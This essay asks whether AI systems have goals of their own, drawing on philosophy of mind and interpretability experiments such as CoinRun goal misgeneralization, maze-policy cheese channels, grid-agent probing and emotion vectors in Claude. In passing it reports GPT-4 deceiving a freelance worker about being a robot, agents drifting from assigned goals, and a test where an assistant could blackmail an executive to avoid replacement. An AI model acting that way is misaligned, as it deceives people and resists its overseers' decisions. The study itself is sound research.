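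Searle's Chinese room example applies to wanting too. Suppose a message asks for the cheapest flight to Lima, and the rules lead the man in the room to pass out symbols that book one. He doesn't want a flight to Lima, or know that anyone else does. Critics often reply that he is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. The critics think this shows only that he can't tell what the system he has memorised understands or wants.

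Dennett replied in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) with a thought experiment about a robot. In it, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a capsule for some four hundred years. A capsule in a fixed place might run out of power, so you put it inside a robot that can move around, find energy and avoid danger. You can't foresee what the robot will face, so it has to work out its own subsidiary goals from its situation and what that means for your survival. Other people's robots will compete with it, and it will have to judge which ones to cooperate with. Some of its projects may last a century, and another robot may even persuade it to abandon you.

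On Searle's view, this robot's only purposes are derived from yours. Dennett points out that biologists such as Richard Dawkins describe organisms as survival machines for their genes, which means we serve our genes roughly as the robot serves its sleeping owner. If serving another's survival makes the robot's purposes derived, ours are derived too, even though no purposes are more real than ours.

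Searle and Dennett each think the other begs the question. Searle would say that nothing can pass on a goal or meaning it doesn't have, and that genes don't want or mean anything, so talk of what evolution built us for is only a figure of speech. Dennett thinks Searle assumes that human thoughts are about things in a special way that no facts about causes and functions could explain.

Searle is right about the word "derived" if derived aboutness is aboutness that someone else's intentional states explain. But this gives an odd result about ownership. If an identical robot arose by chance and competition in a desert, with no designer, its goals would be underived, while the designed robot's goals would belong to the sleeper, even though the two robots have the same parts and do the same things. Searle would reject this result too, because he thought that a computer of any origin lacks the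 causal powers of a brain, so even on his view the robot isn't disqualified by having a designer.

### Goals from training

No one writes the goals of a trained network line by line, so it is less clear who could be lending them. Ruth Millikan's 1984 version of teleosemantics suggests that such a network has functions of its own. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is why hearts have survived. Something can have a function it rarely performs. Few sperm reach an egg, for example, but reaching one is still their function. On this view, a belief-like state represents what its function is to carry information about, and a desire's function is to help bring about what is desired.

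Training, like natural selection, keeps what works, so a network's states may have functions for the same reason. Mutations are random while training adjusts the weights toward lower error, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter. Shepherds chose which dogs to breed, yet a sheepdog wants the sheep in the pen too, and strains at the lead when it sees them. So the fact that engineers choose what counts as error doesn't by itself show that the goal is only theirs.

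It is harder to say which goal selection has produced. The frog that snaps at a lead pellet raises the same problem for representation. Like Shea, Millikan thinks the frog's state represents food, but her reason is that the frog's digestion, which uses the state, needs food. The philosopher Karen Neander looked instead at what the state has the function of responding to. Goldstein and Levinstein report that she took the corresponding state in toads to represent small, dark, moving objects. In the ponds where these animals evolved, food and small, dark, moving objects nearly always occurred together, so selection for one was also selection for the other.

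The same thing happened with a goal in a 2022 experiment by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through levels full of monsters and pits. Every training level had a coin at the right-hand end, and the agent got a reward for reaching the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, dodging the monsters and clearing the pits as skilfully as before.

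If the designers' intention fixes the goal, the agent had the goal of getting the coin and was now failing. Millikan's theory probably gives the same answer, since touching the coin brought the reward that shaped the agent. But that answer predicts the agent's behaviour badly, because an agent that wanted the coin and could reach it would not keep running past it. An interpretationist would say that the goal was to reach the end of the level. The agent may also have had no goal beyond a habit of moving right, which an experimenter could check by building levels that end on the left. The original training levels could not have distinguished these possibilities. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else in a small share of the training levels, the failure became much rarer.

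CoinRun is also evidence against the idea that a trained system's goals are merely borrowed from its designers. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin, but it competently steered toward something nobody had asked for. A thermometer stuck at 22°C also fails to serve its makers' purpose, but it doesn't find its way around obstacles to stay at 22. In the thin sense of "goal", whatever the agent was steering toward was its own goal, even though it acquired that goal by accident.

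*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, objects that nobody has properly justified applying selection-based functions to AI. Networks are artefacts, so their use may matter more than their origin. The abstract proposes "deployment functions" instead. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, its function is to answer them, even if developers trained it to predict text. The function of a part of the chatbot is whatever it does to help the chatbot answer them, even if the engineers don't know about the part. Similarly, Roman builders wanted concrete that would withstand seawater, so the minerals that made it resist cracking had that function, although no Roman knew they existed.

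This proposal suits engineers who want to know why a system fails at its current job. It also allows for misrepresentation, since a part that fails to carry the information it should is malfunctioning. But the abstract is about what internal states represent, and extending the idea to goals would make goals too easy to change. If a collector deployed the CoinRun agent to find coins and a surveyor deployed the same agent to find where levels end, the agent would have a different goal for each, even though nothing inside it or in how it ran was different. On this view, an engineer looking for a dangerous goal that no one intended would find only a malfunction. Deployment functions may be the right way to define a system's purpose, but a system can pursue a goal other than its purpose.

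### Characters and whoever plays them

A user can give a language model a goal in one message and remove it in the next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain this by comparing a chatbot to a performer. Hidden text at the start of the conversation describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues the script. If the user takes the conversation in another direction, the model will play another part. When a chatbot declares its love or threatens someone, it is playing the rejected lover or the rogue machine, both familiar characters in its training text. They write that with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down", meaning that the characters can appear to want things but the underlying model has no goals of its own.

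Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser, because it doesn't settle on a character in advance. Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot that has supposedly thought of an object produces each answer to fit the ones before, and several objects may fit them all. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different one. Someone could test for goals in the same way by asking the model, halfway through a negotiation, what lowest price it has had in mind since the start, and regenerating the reply ten times. If the price keeps changing, the model probably never had one in mind.

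Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a model can get around this by writing the object down in a monologue hidden from the user. Language agents now keep notes and plans, so many of their goals would pass the test. Passing shows that the agent has settled on a goal, but the goal could still belong to a character the agent is playing.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe models as closer to the novelist, calling them "actors or authors". On their account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. They also appeal to representations of characters inside the model, whereas Shanahan and colleagues take no stand on whether there are any. But a novelist has desires of her own, such as finishing the book, and it is unclear whether the model has anything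 similar. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, point out that Marks and colleagues leave open whether the model is like an actor who could take off the mask and pursue other goals, or is neutral machinery with no goals at all.

If one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, lies beneath the characters a model plays, it should show up in all of them. If the model played a miser, a lazy clerk and a rude waiter, and each worked in the flattery that human raters reward, that would suggest that something other than the character was shaping the replies, though it might be only a habit. Shanahan and colleagues deny that there is a schemer behind the characters. They argue that users who trick a chatbot into being abusive bring out another character that its training text made available, not its true self. This was a reasonable view of models that had mostly learned to predict text. Developers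 have since done much more reinforcement learning, and Marks and colleagues ask whether it could produce agency outside any character, and how anyone would notice.

On another view, which Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, each conversation creates an agent with its own goals. A prompt to win at chess would then create the agent and its goal together, so the goal would be as much the agent's own as hunger is a newborn baby's. This view is harder to apply when the goal changes during a conversation. In *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language agents, agents managed investments with one goal, such as low emissions, and were then given a competing one, such as profit. Nearly all the agents that later misstated their original goal described a mixture of the two. If the new instruction had created a new agent, it would be odd for that agent to keep part of the old one's goal.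 It seems more natural to say that one agent's goal had changed.

Berger and Dung discuss a suggestion from Chalmers that a model realises a character, rather than merely playing it, and so really has its goals, if it never drops the part. If an actor behaved as Hamlet in every situation for his whole life, calling him an actor would no longer help anyone predict what he did. This helps with the worry that "helpful assistant" is only a part, because an interpretationist has no reason to call it one if the model plays it in every situation. Berger and Dung add that nobody knows how much persistence is enough, and that playing a character might still differ from being one in the processes inside the model.

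Shanahan and colleagues warn that a chatbot playing a character with an instinct for survival could do as much harm as a person in real danger. Berger and Dung accept that role-play can be harmful but expect it to be less persistent than behavior that comes from a model's own goals. If a model deceives a customer only because it is playing a crooked car dealer, the deception should stop when it changes character, but a model with a deceptive goal of its own could carry the deception from one character to the next.

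### Whether a model means what it writes

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, would say that a model that writes "my goal is to win" hasn't stated a goal or anything else. They argue that words have meaning on a given occasion only because of the speaker's intentions, and that models lack the necessary intentions. Suppose Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, believing it is the flying kind, when everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people judge that she has said something false. So her intention determines what "bat" means here, even though every listener has good reason to think she means a cricket bat.

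Sita's intention needn't be deliberate, as long as her thought about the animal leads her to use the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have even this kind of intention. Software turns "bat" into the same numerical code whichever kind of bat the text is about. Since developers train models to predict tokens, any intentions the models had would be intentions to predict tokens.

Neither reason is convincing. The model starts with the same code for "bat" in every sentence, but once attention brings in the other words, its activations for a bat in a cave differ from those for a bat in a cricket report. And if a training objective determined what a system intends, people, who were shaped by natural selection, would intend only to leave descendants.

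They make a better argument using an imaginary language, English*, whose sentences follow the same patterns as those of English but mean quite different things. A model trained on English* text would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so nothing in the weights makes "bat" mean bats. This is a serious problem for a model that learned only from text, but less so for an agent also trained by acting. If "delete" meant "copy" in English*, an agent trained by carrying out users' requests on real files would be rewarded for different actions than one trained in English, and would end up with different weights.

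Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue in the opposite direction, from meaning to intentions. They first show how much of the meaning in a machine's output can be explained without attributing intentions to the machine. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because the original did. Even new sentences can inherit meaning this way. A simple program that swaps names in existing sentences might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because its words and structure come from text that people wrote. Language models might do the same on a larger scale.

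New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, grew paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction that ended the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference if nobody had ever used it for him.

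Lederman and Mahowald think the simplest explanation of how a model's name can refer to Robespierre is that the model intended it to. Another possible explanation is that the designers' intentions supply the reference. A thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its makers intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* (Wheeler 2025) similarly appeals to design intention to explain how a model's outputs can be true or false, while denying that its names are connected to human chains of communication. Lederman and Mahowald object that one team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be strange if only the first team's model produced meaningful text. They also reject an appeal to the user's intentions, because a random process could have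 generated the same prompt. Nor do they think readers' intentions are enough, because then a frog whose croak sounded like "rain" and reliably preceded rain would be speaking English.

They claim only that this is some evidence of intentions, and they have some sympathy with the view that the new name refers to no one. The game of twenty questions raises a further doubt, which is that the model may not have settled on anyone. The description also fits Saint-Just fairly well, since he sat on the same committee as Robespierre and went to the guillotine on the same day. If the model had not settled on either man, regenerating its answer to "Who is Marion Starlight?" might sometimes produce Robespierre and sometimes Saint-Just. The case for an intention would be much stronger if the answer stayed the same when the description fit both. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that the name has only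 "ersatz" meaning, which readers give it by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. They would say the same of words an ant happened to trace in the sand. But a model, unlike the ant, will usually answer a question about what it wrote.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a test for intentions. Roughly, a system intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. In one example, a user who fears a heart attack asks GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 tells the user to call for emergency help. When the prompt says that an ambulance is already on its way, GPT-4 changes its advice. By this test, it intended to get the user an ambulance. The test rules out a fixed response to the words "heart attack", but it doesn't rule out role-play, since a novelist writing a doctor's lines would change them in the same way.

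### Whether sampling is choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, objects to the way models produce their words. A model gives each possible next token i a score, zᵢ, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature controls how random the result is. Suppose a language model steers the delivery robot and gives "service lift" a score of 4 and "main lift" a score of 0. The probabilities are about 98% and 2% at a temperature of 1, and about 88% and 12% at a temperature of 2. The software then draws one of the two at random, using these probabilities. Keshet argues that such a draw isn't a choice, because the system doesn't weigh the alternatives or commit itself to one.

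This is right about the draw. A random number generator doesn't choose anything, and it would be a mistake to credit a model with free will because its answers vary. But the scores matter more than the draw. If a notice says that the service lift is broken, the model may give "main lift" the higher score instead. The scores depend on something that counts for or against each lift, and that dependence is a better candidate for choosing. An engineer can also remove the randomness by always taking the token with the highest score, and doing so wouldn't change whether the robot is an agent.

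Keshet agrees that freedom has nothing to do with randomness, so the argument has to rest on the claim that models don't recognise reasons as reasons. Keshet supports this partly with Searle's argument and partly with the observation that a model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, without reconciling the two. Such inconsistency is good evidence against commitment, though people are often inconsistent too. Keshet concludes that models are not morally responsible, but this doesn't show that they lack goals of their own, since a toddler can want a biscuit without being morally responsible.

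### The employee's task

A manager asks an accountant to finish the annual report by Friday. The accountant plans her week around it, works out which figures are missing and presses the colleague who has them to send them. Finishing the report is her goal, although it was the manager's idea. So a goal can come from someone else and still belong to the person who pursues it.

The accountant's case doesn't establish the same for machines, because she had desires before the manager spoke. She took on the report because she wants her salary and likes to do things properly. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy while people's design and use still determine its objectives. The accountant's employer determines many of her objectives too, so this alone doesn't distinguish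 a tool from an employee. She differs from the tool because she has other goals, which gave her a reason to accept this one.

A language agent may have a lasting aim of being helpful from post-training. If so, it takes on the goal in the prompt much as the accountant takes on the report. That aim came from training, but people also get many of their lasting aims from genes, parents and schools they didn't choose. If each conversation creates a new agent, that agent has no earlier aims that could lead it to accept the goal, and the goal is part of what it starts with. If models only ever play roles, the goal belongs only to the character being played.

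The agent may also add goals that nobody assigned. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, discuss a safety test in which GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. It asked a freelance worker for help, and the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. The model wrote in its private reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one, and then deceived the worker. Millière and Buckner note that the assigned task wholly determined this apparent intention. The same is true of many of the accountant's intentions, since she rings her colleague only because of the report. The person who sets a task doesn't thereby choose the means, and the sleeper in Dennett's story couldn't approve the means the robot chose.

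Now suppose the manager had put a drug in the accountant's coffee that made her want to finish the report more than anything else. The desire is hers in the sense that it is in her and affects what she does, but she never accepted it and would want to be rid of it if she learned where it came from. A machine's goal can be its own in this sense, whatever its origin, as long as it guides what the machine does. To own a goal as the accountant owns an ordinary task, the machine would have to be able to weigh it against other goals and turn it down. Chatbots already refuse some requests, but a refusal is evidence of this ability only if it comes from such weighing and not from a trained reaction to certain words.

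## Evidence from inside models: goals that can be read and goals that are used

A chatbot that refuses a request after weighing it may write the same refusal as one that refuses because of a trained reaction to certain words. The two would differ in their activations, and some experiments on activations give much stronger evidence than others about which goals a model uses.

### A ladder of evidence

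Suppose a neural network drives the delivery robot, and an engineer suspects that a pattern in its activations stands for the destination. The weakest evidence is decoding, where a probe reads "door 12" from the activations more often than chance. Control is better evidence. The engineer replaces the pattern with the one for door 14, and the robot drives differently. But damaging the robot would also make it drive differently, so she needs specificity too. The robot should go to door 14 and otherwise behave as before, and a random change of the same size shouldn't send it there. The strongest evidence is generality, where the pattern plays the same role on other floors, with other maps and when the robot has to find a new route.

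Even all four together don't establish that the robot has the goal. The yielding robot's network would contain a pattern representing the *other* machine's destination. An engineer could decode that pattern, change it from 12 to 14, and find that on every floor the robot now kept clear of door 14 and otherwise behaved as before. The robot would be using the pattern as a belief about another machine. Generality supports having a goal only if the state functions as a desire everywhere it is used.

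The theories of wanting ask for different amounts of this evidence:

| View | What it takes from the ladder | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | All four kinds of evidence, for a state that does a desire's job | Nothing |
| Interpretationism | Nothing, though control experiments help to predict untested behaviour | A pattern of behaviour that the goal explains |
| Motivational theory | Control, as evidence of what the system is disposed to do | Nothing |
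| Teleosemantics | Decoding and control, as clues to a state's function | A history in which training favoured the state for what it tracks or brings about |
| Reward theory | Evidence that the system represents the outcome | A link from that representation to a learning signal |
| Hedonic theory | Control by a state that evaluates the outcome | Pleasure, which on most versions must be conscious |
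| Stakes | None of it is enough | A life or a commitment that the system could lose |

### Harding's criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, specifies more exactly what such experiments have to show. She proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property of a model's input. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Her criteria concern parts of a system, and she leaves aside what the whole system represents.

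A probe that works on new examples shows that the information is in the model. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher removes the information and checks whether the model gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the researcher erases the information that the subject is singular, each should end up at about 50%. If the model switches to "was" instead, the edit has damaged something else.

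Nobody knows what form of the information the rest of a network uses. Harding therefore requires the edit to reduce the information available to every plausible probe for the property, while leaving probes for other properties nearly unchanged. No researcher can check every probe and every property, so she treats her conditions as an ideal that experiments approach to different degrees.

She tests for misrepresentation by correcting the state instead of erasing it. A model might classify "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because one of its internal states marks "waltzes" as a verb. If changing that state to "noun" improves the classification, the state was misrepresenting the word.

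*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes the concept less general and so less useful for explanation. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to reliable success at some tasks.

Goals create another difficulty for the misrepresentation criterion. A state that represents the position of a goal square can be wrong, and a researcher can correct it by looking at the grid. But an order isn't wrong just because nobody has carried it out yet, so there is nothing to correct. Harding's criteria work well for records, including records of where a target is, but need an addition to identify orders.

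### Reading a map of the grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues studied the internals of a language agent running on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI published in 2025. The agent received a grid as text, with one token for each cell, and had to reach a goal square one move at a time, writing out its reasoning before each move. Rotating the grid, reflecting it or swapping the start with the goal did not significantly change the agent's performance. This suggests that it was responding to the task and not to quirks of a layout.

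The researchers trained probes on the activations at the last three tokens before the reasoning began. Each probe classified every cell as wall, open floor, agent or goal. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe got 39% of cells right, while a small neural network got 76%. The neural network was much better at finding the goal than at finding walls. It tended to mark several cells around the true position as the goal, but even on 15-by-15 grids its best guess was less than two steps away on average.

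After the agent had reasoned, the accuracy of this map fell from about 75% to 60%, while another decoder's accuracy at recovering the agent's next move from its activations rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. For sequences of five or more moves, the decoder did better with the activations from before the reasoning, though it got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The reasoning seems to replace a rough map and a vague plan with a decision about the next move.

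These results come from decoding, and most of what the probes decoded was a record of where things were in the grid. A model could represent the position of the goal square just as well if a user had only asked it to describe the grid. Comparing the decoded map with the agent's moves bears more directly on whether the agent was trying to reach the goal. On average, about 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid would have been correct if the decoded map had been accurate. That is consistent with an agent heading for the goal with an inaccurate map. Some of these matches must be due to chance, however, because two of the four directions in an open grid are often equally good, so even a wrong map will make some bad moves look correct.

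The evidence for control was weak. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from grids where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the tokens they had probed had no effect. The agent's moves changed only when they edited every layer at once, either at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer. Editing every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid.

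### The useless key

In one version of the task, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, now useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. In another version, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up that key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

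The agent could have pursued the key as a goal, out of habit, or because the key distracted it. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the task in the prompt competed with associations from training, since keys usually mean progress in games. The prompt also explained what keys and doors do, so the agent may sometimes have acted as if there were a locked door somewhere. In that case, the key was only a means of reaching the goal square, and the agent was wrong about needing it.

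Each possibility predicts different behavior. If collecting the key was a goal, the agent should go well out of its way for it and find another route when a wall blocks the first. If the key was a distraction, the agent should go after it less often when it is farther away. If the agent had a habit of moving toward the letter K, it should keep doing so even when the prompt explains that K marks a puddle. And if the agent was acting on a mistake about doors, it should stop making detours when told that there are none.

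The existing results are best explained as distraction. The agent fetched the key every time it needed one, so it was able to, but it left the useless key alone in 83% of runs. The 75% figure is also less striking than it sounds, because about 97% of the agent's moves in that grid were optimal and a mistaken move has a fair chance of going toward the key anyway. An interpretationist could still credit the agent with a slight preference for keys, since this helps predict which of two equal paths it will take. A representationalist would withhold judgment until someone found a state that produces the detours and tested whether it also produces new ways of getting the key.

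### The gap between belief and action

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked why a language model agent makes bad moves in a grid. The agent may have a wrong picture of the grid, favour the wrong outcome, or get both right and still make a move that doesn't fit them. They recorded 200 runs of GPT-OSS-20B, with 3,194 decisions in total, in a 9-by-9 grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. At each step the agent saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, but none of its earlier moves.

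Probes supplied an estimate of the agent's beliefs, in the form of a probability for each possible state of the task. For its preferences, the researchers worked backward from its choices and assigned each state a value, g, so that the agent's moves tended to lead to states with higher values. The belief–action gap, R, is the value the agent gives up by not making the best move, given its beliefs:

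$$R=\max_{a'}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

Here q is the probability the probes give each state s, a is the move the agent made, a′ ranges over all four moves, and T(s, a) is the state that a leads to from s.

Suppose the probes give an 80% probability that the agent is in one cell and a 20% probability that it is in another. From the first cell, going up leads to a state worth 5 and going right to one worth 2. From the second, going up leads to a state worth 1 and going right to one worth 4. Going up is then worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 on average, and going right is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4. If the agent goes right, R is 4.2 − 2.4 = 1.8. If the agent had full information about its position, it could always choose the better move and get 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8 on average. That information would therefore be worth another 0.6,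 which the researchers measure separately.

They compared the moves the agent made after reasoning with moves they forced it to make straight from the prompt:

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the exact state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Probe finds the agent's exact cell | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe finds it to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |
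| Probe detects whether the agent has the key | 100% | 89.5% |

After reasoning, the agent's moves matched its decoded beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become vaguer. So the improvement doesn't seem to come from more precise beliefs about the grid.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps are not on quite the same scale. In states not used for fitting, the values fitted before reasoning predicted only 29.2% of moves, and those fitted after reasoning predicted 45.2%. Guessing among four moves would get 25%. Part of the gap before reasoning may therefore reflect a poor estimate of the agent's preferences rather than a failure to act on them.

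The clearest examples of a gap don't depend on these estimates. In three cases the agent walked into a wall, even though the model correctly answered that the way was blocked when the researchers asked it about the same grid. Okcu and colleagues point out that such questions may bring out information that the model didn't use in its original decision. Because of this, decoding and asking are both weak evidence about what guides a system.

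The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced an immediate choice. The probability of the agent's eventual move averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter, and the preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In a smaller set of decisions, where they also questioned the model about the grid, they recorded 682 changes of preferred move. At least one answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 2.1% of those changes.

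### Changing the text and changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues then tested for control in two ways. First, they took the prompt from one decision and attached part of the reasoning from another, which had ended in a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning an average probability of about 0.6 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the prompt's original move. They also added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. This usually switched the decision, and did so in 62.5% of cases even when the model had already given the move it would otherwise have made a probability of at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

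The other method was steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs. The researchers steered at up to twelve tokens at the end of the reasoning, where they could predict quite well how settled the model's choice was. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random pattern of the same size. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with activations from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

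The researchers reject the conclusion that the activations play no part in the decision. They tested only certain layers, directions and kinds of edit, and they had no steering pattern already known to work on this model that could have confirmed the method. The same information may also exist elsewhere in the model, so changing it at one site need not change the outcome. The failure is also less surprising because the readout at this site predicted how settled the choice was, not which move the model would choose.

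Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, found that the same steering method can work in one model and fail in another. Their probes predicted the kinds of events coming up in stories that four models were writing. In a model called OLMo, they used a probe to find a direction for social events, such as changes in a relationship. Pushing the model's activations along that direction raised or lowered the share of those events as intended, but only when the pushes were strong, and the writing got somewhat worse. In Gemma the probes predicted the next event about as well, but steering gave no comparable control, which suggests that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the state it detects can be used to steer a model.

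The transplants in the grid are strong evidence that the written reasoning controls this agent's moves, and it plays much of the role that a representationalist expects of an inner state. But the borrowed reasoning came from another moment in the same task, so it changed which move seemed best for reaching the goal, not the goal itself. To change the goal, an experimenter would have to borrow reasoning from an agent with a different task, such as reaching the bottom-left corner. The text would have changed the agent's goal if the agent then worked out its own moves to that corner from its new position, but not if it only followed the borrowed moves as directions.

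### The maze-solving network

An earlier experiment came closer to changing what a system pursued. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco's team had trained to find cheese in mazes. It had 3.5 million weights, far fewer than a typical language model. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When it was placed elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, much as the same team's CoinRun agent ran past the coin. Predictions based on three distances in the maze, such as the number of steps to the cheese from the fork where the two routes split, were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing cheese.

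About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel was a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, laid out like the maze. They replaced the activity of these channels with their activity from other mazes. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. When it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. The effect is therefore fairly specific to the position of the cheese, though the 11% suggests that the channels also carry other information.

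The researchers could also redirect the network by raising one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage. The network then often went to the part of the maze corresponding to that number instead of to the real cheese. The method worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

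Mini and colleagues call these channels representations of a goal. Editing them changed where the network went, but the edits may have worked like a false smell of cheese, which can send a mouse to the wrong door without changing its desires. Another result supports this reading. When the researchers calculated the difference that cheese makes to the activations and subtracted it, the network usually behaved as if the cheese were hidden. The subtraction seems to have changed a record of where the cheese is without changing the tendency to go there.

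They had one better candidate for a change of goal, a pattern that drew the network toward the top-right corner. They suggest that it raises the priority of going there. But they obtained the pattern by comparing the original maze with one that had an open path further into the corner, so it too may have carried information about the maze to the rest of the network. To distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter could leave every sign of cheese and walls alone and look for an edit that, in mazes of every shape, made the network go to the corner and ignore cheese right beside it.

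### Emotion representations and preferences

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found states in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier language model, that look more like evaluations than records. They had the model write about 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate", in which a character felt that emotion. They then averaged the model's activations for each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions, which gave them one direction, or vector, for each word. The vectors responded to meaning as well as vocabulary. In a message from someone who had taken Tylenol and felt great, raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made the "terrified" vector more active.

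The researchers then wrote 64 activities and asked the model to choose between every pair in both orders, 4,032 choices in all. They used these choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities tended to score higher the more strongly their descriptions activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71), and lower the more strongly they activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

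To test whether emotion vectors control the model's choices, the researchers added one to the model's activations while it read half of the activities, and left the other half unsteered. "Blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model chose half the time against a given rival would win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and about 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the vectors associated with higher scores in the first experiment also tended to raise scores when added (a correlation of 0.85).

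This is evidence of control, and also of some specificity, because different emotions had different and predictable effects. The same vectors also affected a very different kind of decision, so there is some generality too. In a test where an AI assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid replacement, adding the "desperate" vector to an early version of the model made blackmail more common, and adding the "calm" vector made it much rarer. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, also found the correlation between emotions and preferences in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than Claude from another developer.

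The steering might have changed what the model took an activity to be like, rather than how much it favoured that activity. Similarly, a brochure full of delighted employees may lead someone to choose data entry by misleading them about the work. If the steering worked this way, it would have the same problem as the cheese. But evaluations and descriptions are harder to separate here, because how attractive an option seems is part of what makes someone choose it. The vectors fit Butlin's functional conditions for a state that feels good or bad well, since they apply to a particular option and make the model more or less likely to choose it.

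An active emotion vector doesn't show whose evaluation it represents. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors follow whichever emotion matters for the text at that point and don't keep a running record of the assistant's own state. The model used one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other party's. Both sets worked the same way for the user, the assistant, and two characters called Person 1 and Person 2. So an active "desperate" vector may concern a bankrupt merchant in a story or the assistant about to send an email. The vector represents desperation, but something else must determine whether the model describes desperation or acts on it. The researchers stress that their findings do not imply that the model feels anything.

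### What would answer the sceptic

A sceptic can accept all these results and reply that a mechanism can control behaviour without the system wanting anything. Turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature it steers toward, but nobody thinks the dial is a desire. Anthropic's own summary of the emotion study compares the model to an actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

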